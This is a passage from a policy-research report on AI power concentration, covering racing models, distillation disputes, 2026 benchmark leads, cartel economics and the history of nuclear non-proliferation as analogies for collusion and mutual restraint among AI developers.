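A lead also affects how careful competitors are while they still have rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

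A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race, and when it is small, a team can win by taking risks.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

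| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing, because they then have little to gain by reducing safety. In the two-team case, a team that reduces safety by one point in a hundred raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, and the two effects cancel out.

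When capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the distance Δ between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the runner-up lets it win, the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of roughly s − Δ. It therefore stays out as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With an enmity e of 1 and a gap Δ of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

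Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the two-team case above, with capabilities public, halving enmity cuts it from 42% to 23%.

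These results point to a drawback of relying on rivals to restrain one another. A close race makes it harder for one holder to dominate, but it also pushes all of them to take risks, while a comfortable lead gives the leader room for caution. Cotra notes the same tension. The dictator's council in the previous section made power-sharing safer by letting allies see more, but in this model seeing more can make a disaster more likely. This is partly because the teams learn about one another's capability but have no way to agree on precautions and check that everyone has taken them.

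The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, so it can't be evidence that this would happen. If finishing three months behind is nearly as good as finishing first, enmity is low and teams have much less reason to cut corners. But teams that wrongly believe the winner takes all could still cut them.

### What closes a lead

Forethought thinks the most convincing reason to doubt that one country would outgrow the rest is that followers can copy the leader. They can skip the failed attempts the leader made while finding out what works. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that performance rose as the model spent longer thinking. In Forethought's view, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Other groups would probably have had the idea eventually, since they read the same papers and run into the same problems.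 Knowledge also spreads when staff change employers and when spies and hackers steal it.

Shared suppliers also narrow leads. A better Nvidia chip helps every customer that can get it. A cloud company that serves two rival developers can't easily reserve all its improvements for one of them, and may not want to.

Compute limits how fast a leader can pull away. Most ideas in AI research need testing on chips, so a million AI researchers with no more chips than before would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the largest training runs could grow by another factor of 10,000 before power and other limits stopped them, probably within a decade. Software could improve faster than that, but only if improving it required few large experiments.

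A follower that copies every advance can still have a small fraction of the leader's capability if progress is fast. If copying always takes six months, the leader is four times as capable as the follower when capability doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. To keep the leader's advantage to fourfold in the faster case, the follower would have to copy each advance within two months.

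Some of these forces may also weaken as AI takes over the research. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a laboratory staffed by AI. Cyberattacks on a leader with better AI would also be harder. The argument seems right about gossip and researchers changing jobs, but theft might become more valuable, because anyone who stole a copy of the leader's model would have the AI that does its research.

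Commerce is harder to stop. Competition between AI holders could help outsiders even if the holders never intended to restrain one another. Forethought imagines American AI telling German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. The factories, and then the robots, would be in Germany. A single American company selling this advice could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed, the German firms might keep most of them. Competition helps outsiders in this way only while the holders sell their best models. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party to check that they do.

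### The dispute over distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The strong model answers thousands of questions, and the weaker one learns to produce similar answers. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US companies' models on an industrial scale, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The US agencies say these developers extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and often used resellers called "transfer stations" to evade restrictions on access from China. They also say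 the Chinese government probably knew. Their most contested claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not a supplement to it.

Part of the case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3. Both American models came out in the second half of 2025, months after R1 first appeared in January. They may have contributed to later versions, but they can't explain the original R1, the model that first persuaded many people that China was catching up.

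Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. An earlier Reuters review found that Chinese military and security-linked institutions had also used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

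Chinese developers distil American models at scale, but it is less clear how much of their progress this explains. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, according to a US official, Chinese regulators defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting on theft of intellectual property but promised nothing concrete.

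American companies have a reason to attribute all Chinese progress to distillation, because it would mean they are further ahead than they look and can protect their lead by guarding their models. Chinese developers would rather take credit for their own work. In October 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, which would be surprising if its developer, Moonshot, had only imitated American answers. But the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Distillation is probably better at keeping followers close to the leader than at helping them overtake it.

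The agencies advise American companies to share information about suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers they give them. If this works, Chinese companies should fall further behind, which would help settle the argument. Following the advice would also mean that competitors were cooperating to exclude other competitors, and some ordinary customers might get worse answers without knowing why.

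### Leads in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work into a single index. When it launched the current version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, Google took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic regained the lead in November.

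| Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 46 (October) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek and Z.AI, China | 32 (October) |

The top three scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

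The ranking of models depends on the test and on the user's budget. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index and Neon costs $6.44, so someone with a fixed budget could run about four copies of Neon for each copy of Fable.

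Google's return to the top group shows how quickly a well-resourced follower can recover. Its previous large model scored only 30 on the older version of the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's next one arrived more than seven months later and scored 53, level with OpenAI's best. Google owns more compute than anyone else, so a smaller company might not have caught up.

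The best Chinese model was 12 points behind the leader in October, and the best model whose *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download was 26 points behind. On the previous version of the index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model had been only 3 points. Artificial Analysis had since replaced several tests with harder ones and kept more of the questions private, so the wider gap doesn't show that Chinese developers suddenly slowed down. The old tests may have overstated how good these models were, or the new ones may focus more on what they do badly. The lead formula also uses months, and points don't convert to months at a steady rate. Google gained 9 points between two releases four weeks apart, while other gains of that size have taken much longer.

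The compute gap is easier to interpret. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 1 to 14. Horinger was one of China's largest data centres, and Colossus 2 was the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only one site in each country and leaves out the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. SpaceX's own AI lab also trails the three leaders, so a huge data centre does not guarantee a leading model.

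The index scores cover only models that outsiders can test. The lead in internal models matters most for the balance of power, and a developer could hold a large one while a competitor ranked first on every public list.

### From capability to power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first holder of vastly superhuman AI might, for example, automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or prevent anyone else from developing comparable AI. It calls these possibilities speculative.

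A 64-fold lead in research effort could produce a much smaller lead in the number or quality of weapons. If each doubling of effort increased useful military technology by only 20%, a made-up but not unreasonable figure, the six doublings in a 64-fold lead would triple it. The leader would still have to build what it had designed. A much weaker state with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines could also do unacceptable damage to an attacker, unless the new technology could find the submarines.

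For dominance, the leader has to outweigh all its rivals together, so its share of the world's compute matters. A holder with a tenth of the compute would need software nine times as efficient as everyone else's for its research effort to match their combined effort. With a quarter of the compute, roughly what Google owns, it would need software three times as efficient. Inverting the lead formula gives the time required:

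| Doubling time of software efficiency | Lead needed with 25% of compute | Lead needed with 10% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19 months | 38 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1 month | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |

These figures are rough. They assume that rivals pool their efforts perfectly and use all their chips for AI research. Both assumptions are false, and both make the required lead look longer than it is. On the other hand, a holder that rents its compute could lose it as soon as its suppliers became worried. American firms together already own most of the world's compute, so a US government that took control of all of theirs would need no software lead over the rest of the world.

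Turning research into physical strength is harder still for a single company. Forethought imagines a developer with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. The company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's within nine months. Forethought originally guessed that such capital would double about once a year, which would make overtaking take nearly nine years. It has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if a software explosion happens first.

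The company's own government would probably intervene long before then. It has soldiers and police, and it can monitor the company or take it over. For this reason, Forethought considers a private company less likely to end up ruling the world than a project led by a government. Other countries could threaten a leading state with war or withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain. A later section examines whether such threats, or sabotage, would work.

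But this protection may weaken over time. Cotra imagines police and armed forces that need AI to defend against other AI, and come to rely on one company because no other company's AI is good enough. If that AI were loyal to the chief executive, the government's soldiers would no longer be much of a check. A company could also make a temporary lead permanent by legal means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions buying up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, filing huge numbers of patents, and shaping regulation while the company still has unusual influence.

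The winner could therefore plausibly take all only if capability doubled within weeks or a few months and the leader kept its methods and models from rivals, retained its compute, and avoided a government takeover. The public leads of late 2026 are small and change hands too often to suggest that anyone is close to a decisive lead.

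## Cartels and nuclear powers in the historical record

Price-fixing companies and nuclear-armed states have both been in a similar position to the few firms or states that might control advanced AI. Each group was small, its members distrusted one another, and no higher authority would enforce their promises to one another. Some of these groups fell apart within months, while others lasted for decades and harmed people outside the group.

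### Why rivals can collude at all

Suppose three firms sell the same product at the same cost. They agree on a high price that earns them 30 a year in total, or 10 each. Any one of them can cut its price slightly, take every customer and earn almost 30. If the firms competed only once, all three would do this and the agreement would be worthless.

If they meet every year, the others can respond to a cheat by cutting their own prices to cost, after which nobody earns a profit. The cheat has then given up 10 a year for good in exchange for 30 once. As in the model of the ruler and two groups, let *d* be the value today of a unit of profit one period from now. Ten a year for ever is worth 10/(1 − d), which is at least 30 if d is at least two thirds. For *n* firms that share a profit P equally, honesty pays if

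(P/n) / (1 − d) ≥ P, which simplifies to d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five. It rises because each additional firm reduces the share every firm gets by colluding, while a firm that cheats can still take the whole market. The size of the market does not affect the threshold. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) stress in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that firms can collude this way without talking to each other. They also warn that the theory shows when collusion is possible but is little help in predicting whether a particular industry will collude.

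The condition gets stricter if rivals are slow to notice. With a detection lag of *k* periods, the cheat takes the whole profit k times before the price war starts, which is worth P(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d). Honesty now pays if

dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive this for two firms whose prices stay fixed for several periods, and the same derivation works for any number of firms. With three firms, the required minimum is 0.67, so if d is 0.9, collusion can survive a lag of three periods (0.9³ is 0.73) but not four (0.9⁴ is 0.66).

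| Firms | Lowest d if rivals respond after one period | Longest survivable lag if d is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2 periods |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 period |

An interest rate of 11% a year gives a d of about 0.9, so three ordinary firms could tolerate a lag of three years. Interest rates alone therefore shouldn't break many cartels. The members must be impatient for some other reason, such as the prospect of bankruptcy.

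Cartels also have trouble detecting cheating, because a firm that suddenly sells nothing may not be able to tell whether another member undercut it or its customers stopped buying. If members always give each other the benefit of the doubt, they will all cheat and blame the market. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, the best available scheme is to start a price war of limited length after every bad period, even though nobody has cheated. Better information would make these price wars unnecessary, just as a dictator's allies don't need to revolt after a bad harvest if a council can see the accounts.

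Unequal capacity also makes a cartel harder to sustain. Suppose two firms differ in how much they can produce, and the smaller one can't serve the whole market. Even if they divide sales in the way that best discourages cheating, the lowest d that can sustain collusion equals the larger firm's share of total capacity. If the larger firm has 60% of capacity, d must be at least 0.6, and if it has 90%, at least 0.9. The larger firm gains more by cheating, and its rival can do less to punish it afterwards. A growing lead undermines collusion for much the same reason that it undermines mutual restraint.

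### A prize that ends the game

The threat of future punishment deters a firm only if it expects to be around to suffer it. If in every period there is a chance *r* that an invention will wipe out the existing firms, their discount factor falls from d to d(1 − r). For three firms with a d of 0.9, collusion fails once r exceeds about 26%. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that competition authorities have less to fear from collusion in innovative markets.

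Growth has the opposite effect, because it makes future profits larger than today's. Market growth of 50% a year exactly offsets a one-in-three annual chance of being wiped out. The AI industry combines rapid growth with rapid innovation, so the theory doesn't clearly predict whether its members could sustain a price cartel. Growth also tends to attract new firms, which makes collusion harder.

In that model the invention is equally likely whether or not anyone cheats. An agreement to hold back research is more fragile, because a member would get the invention by cheating. To extend the model, suppose a member that secretly continues its research has a chance *q* of getting so far ahead that the others can never punish it. If it succeeds, it earns the full 30 a year permanently, worth 30/(1 − d). If it fails, it gets nothing. Keeping the agreement is worth 10/(1 − d), so a member does at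 least as well by keeping it only if *q* is no more than one third, or 1/n for n members.

If cheating is certain to bring permanent victory, no agreement among two or more members can hold, however much weight (d) they give the future. Patience holds an ordinary cartel together, but here it equally raises the value of permanent victory and permanent cooperation.

The members can still save the agreement by catching a cheat before it finishes, which lowers q, the chance that cheating succeeds. They can also punish failed cheating with more than the loss of future profits. If honesty is worth 100 to a member, successful cheating 300, and failed cheating −200, the agreement survives as long as q is at most 0.6. A later section covers proposals to deter states from racing for AI dominance, which rely on such penalties.

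### What real cartels did

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price-cutting would defeat most cartels. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) summarises his account, in which firms agree to restrict output, then cheat in secret until a price war breaks out. Stigler thought the temptation to cheat was strongest when customers were large, since one secret discount could then win much of the market. He thought the best way for a cartel to prevent cheating was to fix market shares, because a member can hide a discount more easily than a jump in its sales.

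Cartels have been more successful than Stigler expected. Levenstein and Suslow compared studies of cartels from different periods and legal systems. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), they added a sample of 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union.

| Sample | Number of cartels | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels, 1920–1939 | 71 | 8.3 years, or 3.7 without those that the Second World War cut short |
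| US prosecutions, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 years |
| Legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 years |
| International cartels convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 years |

Cartel lifetimes vary widely around the averages. In the older samples, roughly half of the cartels lasted less than five years, but between 12% and 37% lasted ten or more. A cartel in the pesticide aluminium phosphide collapsed after eleven months when one producer undercut the target price. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

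None of these samples is random. Prosecutors are unlikely to notice a cartel that fails within weeks, and nobody knows how long undetected cartels last. Some cartels continued to meet for years with little effect on prices, so a long-lived cartel isn't always a successful one.

Cartel members often cheated, but cheating seldom ended the cartel. In the 2006 survey, cartels most often failed because outsiders entered the market or because members couldn't agree on how to adjust the deal when conditions changed. Among the 81 later cartels, Levenstein and Suslow attributed only six break-ups mainly to cheating. The makers of vitamin B6 abandoned their cartel after Chinese producers outside it went from 3% of the world market in 1991 to 48% in 1993.

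Members of successful cartels monitored one another closely. They reported their sales to trade associations or outside auditors, or sold through a joint agency. About a third of the 81 cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their allotted share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. This may only mean that cartels in trouble resort to punishment. The finding is also compatible with the repeated-game model, in which a threat that works never has to be carried out.

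The evidence that patience helps cartels last is mixed. Cartels with a member close to bankruptcy were less stable, as the theory predicts, but market interest rates had no apparent effect on the 81 international cartels. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) examined over 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that they were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

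Competition authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels in the sample. This figure overstates their reach, because the sample contains only cartels that they caught. Still, the authorities effectively turned members against each other by offering immunity to the first to confess. After the United States made its offer more generous in 1993, applications for immunity rose from about one a year to two a month.

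Firms used the offer selectively. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, confessed to fixing the price of methionine, an animal-feed additive. That cartel had stopped being profitable because Monsanto refused to join it. Rhône-Poulenc didn't mention its still-profitable cartel in methylglucamine, a chemical for which two firms controlled the entire world market.

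When cartels were legal, they operated openly, sometimes published their contracts, and mostly ended because of wars or quarrels over market shares, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. The Japanese export cartels, which lasted longest on average, had their government's active support. These precedents are worrying for outsiders if an AI cartel's members include the governments that would normally break it up.

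Neither the survey nor the 2010 study covers state-run cartels such as OPEC, because governments have goals other than profit. The history of nuclear weapons is a better guide to how states behave when only a few of them control a powerful technology.

### The American monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In that time it could in principle have used its bombs, or the threat of them, to stop anyone else from building any, and some people wanted it to. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if a country not firmly allied with the United States started to make atomic weapons, a truly realistic United States would destroy that country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned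 for disarmament, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control.

The American nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. When David Lilienthal, the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, briefed President Truman in April 1947, none was assembled and ready for use. A dozen bombs of the Nagasaki type would have killed huge numbers of people but would not have disarmed a country the size of the Soviet Union. American planners expected the Red Army to respond to an atomic attack by overrunning Western Europe. Meanwhile, the United States had cut its forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million.

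Bad forecasts also mattered. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, and as late as the summer of 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days of the Soviet test, but the United States had taken years to detect the programme behind it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American design, had also given the Soviet Union a copy of it.

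Moral objections and a war-weary public also held Truman back, and historians disagree about how much each reason mattered. Several of these reasons might not apply to a firm or state with very advanced AI. It might be able to disarm a rival without killing millions, and it wouldn't have to persuade tired soldiers to fight. But it might also overestimate its lead and see no need to act until it was too late.

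The United States' nuclear monopoly didn't let it dominate even smaller disputes. In June 1948 the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bomb, blockaded West Berlin and maintained the blockade for almost a year.

The United States also tried to negotiate. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mining. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

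Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months before discussing controls. That July, with the talks still under way, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

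Each side had reason to fear the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. Even after disarming, the United States would still have known how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its only clear military advantage with no way to check what the Soviet Union, a closed country, was doing. Only two parties mattered, which is the easiest number for an agreement, but the United States was far ahead, neither side could see what the other was doing, and the Soviet Union could expect to do better by catching up than by agreeing.

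### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

Twenty years later the same two states "joined forces" to draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promised not to help others get the bomb. The other signatories promised not to acquire it, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

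Some scholars see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states, while others see it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine the two views in a game-theoretic model. They argue that most states would prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, and will stay unarmed if they expect their neighbours to do the same. A few states want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them. Because coercion takes substantial resources, the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly.

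For example, suppose there are 100 states and each of two superpowers can coerce four of them. If five states insist on having the bomb, neither superpower can stop them all alone, but together they can, and the other 95 can then safely remain unarmed. If fifteen insist, several will succeed, their neighbours will want bombs too, and the problem will soon be too large for the superpowers to handle.

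The superpowers had a second reason to act together. If the United States alone threatened to abandon an ally over its nuclear programme, the Soviet Union could win that ally over by offering protection. Each would therefore press its own clients only if it trusted the other not to take advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of some other states.

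The paper's evidence comes from archives on how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and from a data set of their reactions when states refused to join or broke the rules. The superpowers put pressure on reluctant states and mostly avoided helping each other's troublesome clients. The paper finds that these reactions fit the model's predictions, and concludes that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

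In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about what looked like South African preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. Both put pressure on the South African government, which didn't go ahead. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear security, points out that the two superpowers cooperated on this even while they were backing opposite sides in the Horn of Africa.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest a reason for the delay. The superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. They changed their minds after France and China got the bomb, or were close to getting it, and became harder to control.

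Leopoldo Nuti, a historian, disputes this in a collection of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. He thinks the superpowers reached agreement because the Soviet Union could now strike the United States, so each needed to stabilise Europe. The Soviet government cared most about keeping the bomb from West Germany. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that an Indian or Pakistani bomb wouldn't cause serious international tension, and the Soviet Union did not criticise India for testing a nuclear device in 1974.

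The United States made exceptions too. It tried to stop Israel and Pakistan from building bombs, then settled for asking both countries not to test or reveal their weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan useful, Defence Secretary Harold Brown said the United States would set aside its objections for the time being. Both superpowers apparently enforced the treaty most strictly when doing so did little harm to their other interests. Collusion of this kind does happen, but even the colluders can't rely on it.

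A more basic objection to the cartel reading is that the states without nuclear weapons gained too. Carnegie Endowment (2010) argues that the superpowers couldn't force these states to give up the right to build weapons, so the rules had to serve their core interests. Many also had a superpower patron and could do without their own bomb if they trusted that patron to protect them. For a country like Denmark or Peru, a treaty that stops its neighbours from getting the bomb is probably worth far more than the option to build one.

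In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, counts only ten that have ever acquired them. She attributes much of this to the superpowers' success in limiting competition among suppliers of nuclear technology, as a cartel does. This limit on competition probably made most people safer.

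But the terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were unequal. Inspectors check the civil nuclear plants of states without the bomb, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide what to open to inspection. The promise to negotiate disarmament had no deadline and no penalty. The world's stock of warheads rose from under 40,000 when the treaty took effect in 1970 to over 60,000 in the mid-1980s, almost all of them American or Soviet. States without the bomb do have one safeguard, because any member can leave with three months' notice. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

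The treaty was therefore collusion, and a fairly good deal for most outsiders. It was also mutual restraint, because each superpower gave up the option of giving its allies nuclear weapons on the understanding that the other would do the same.

### The same conditions help restraint and collusion

The cartel condition depends on the number of members, how quickly they notice cheating, and how much they value the future. It doesn't depend on what they have agreed to do, so it applies to an agreement not to train models above a certain size just as it does to an agreement to charge 30% more. Few members, visible conduct and long horizons should therefore help AI holders both restrain one another and collude against everyone else.

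The historical record mostly fits the view that rivals cooperate when they are similar in strength, can monitor one another, and expect to deal with each other for a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on nuclear controls in 1946, when their strength was very unequal and neither could see inside the other's programme. By 1968 they were closer to parity, had spy satellites, and expected to live with each other for a long time. They then began to limit their own arms race and, at the same time, worked together to limit other states' nuclear weapons. Cartels also lasted longer when they monitored their members well, and broke up sooner when a member was about to go bankrupt.

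The number of members seems to matter less than the formula suggests. The 81 cartels had 7.4 members on average, and one shipping cartel had 35. Large cartels generally relied on a trade association to collect information and settle disputes. A standards body for AI developers might do the same for a safety agreement, or for a cartel presented as one.

Favourable conditions don't guarantee collusion. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the superpowers had every means of acting together but didn't, because the Soviet Union saw no reason to. Two agreements between the same pair of rivals are also a small sample. The inference should carry some weight mainly because the theory predicts it and the cartel data support it.

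If it is right, other safety measures besides inspections would also help a cartel. Longer contracts and more stable companies would make it easier to keep promises about prices as well as safety.

The details of a reform can still favour mutual restraint over collusion, or the reverse. Ivaldi and colleagues note that data on individual firms help a cartel more than industry totals do, but that even detailed data are of little use to it if they arrive late. A safety agreement could therefore require prompt reports on dangerous capabilities but only late, aggregated figures on prices and customers. This would help less if the agreement also limited how many models members released, because the figures used to check compliance could also help members enforce a cartel.

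Outsiders can also disrupt collusion directly. The US government used to buy vaccines in a few very large orders so that a cartel member would gain more by undercutting the others, and they would have to wait longer to punish it. Large buyers of AI could try something similar. Offering immunity to the first member that confesses can also threaten a secret price deal without affecting a published safety rule. But this requires an authority that is independent of the members, and it wouldn't deter a government from colluding.

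New entrants have broken up more cartels than cheating has, so outsiders who fear high prices have reason to welcome them. But a new entrant can break up a safety agreement in the same way, so it is harder to judge whether entry is good for outsiders overall.

### Where AI differs from uranium and from price-fixing

A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants and years of work to make, so knowing how a bomb works isn't enough to build one. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that a thief can copy in hours, and rivals can imitate parts of it by distillation. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and methods improve. More and more actors then find it worth acquiring, and keeping it from them may eventually take more than the enforcers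 can sustain.

In the example with 100 states, the number of states to be coerced would then rise every year while the superpowers' budget stayed the same. A treaty that kept the most capable AI in a few hands might therefore work for a while and then fail quickly. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because few companies can make them and large clusters are hard to hide. Restricting chips would give the enforcers more control over who trains the next frontier model than over who runs last year's.

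Most countries also gave up very little when they renounced the bomb, which has almost no civilian use. If AI comes to do most economic work, a country that renounced the best models would give up much of its future income. The superpowers offered peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint, but the peaceful uses of a general-purpose AI model are hard to separate from the rest. Fewer states would willingly comply with limits on AI, and the kind of bargain that made nuclear enforcement manageable might not be available. The superpower cooperation that supported the nuclear bargain has itself faltered in recent years, according to a 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute.

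The comparison with price-fixing is limited because cheating is easier to detect in a cartel than among AI developers. A firm that secretly cuts its price gains only by selling more, so its rivals lose customers and its buyers know about the cut. An AI developer that breaks a promise to slow down can keep the resulting model for its own research, where neither customers nor rivals see it.

AI developers may also have shorter horizons than makers of vitamins. For example, three developers might face an ordinary interest rate of 1% a month and each expect a breakthrough to end the current competition. If they expect it in five years on average, with the risk spread evenly over time, the longest detection lag they can tolerate under the cartel condition is 15 months. The limit falls to 7 months if they expect the breakthrough in two years, and to 2 months if they expect it in six months. These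 figures assume that cheating doesn't make the breakthrough more likely. If it does, the limit depends on the chance of success, and even a short lag may be too long.

Price cartels also differ from agreements to develop AI cautiously in what happens when they collapse. A cartel's collapse starts a price war, and customers pay less. If an AI agreement collapses, its members start racing, which may bring the public cheaper models but also a greater risk of disaster. Outsiders can therefore welcome the end of a cartel without reservation, but they may need to preserve one part of an AI agreement while breaking up another.

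## War games and experiments with AI agents

No past cartel or nuclear power had advanced AI, so researchers have also simulated rivalry between the firms or states that control it. Some have asked people to play AI companies and governments. Others have had AI models set prices in competition with each other, or lead rival states through a simulated nuclear crisis.

### People playing companies and governments

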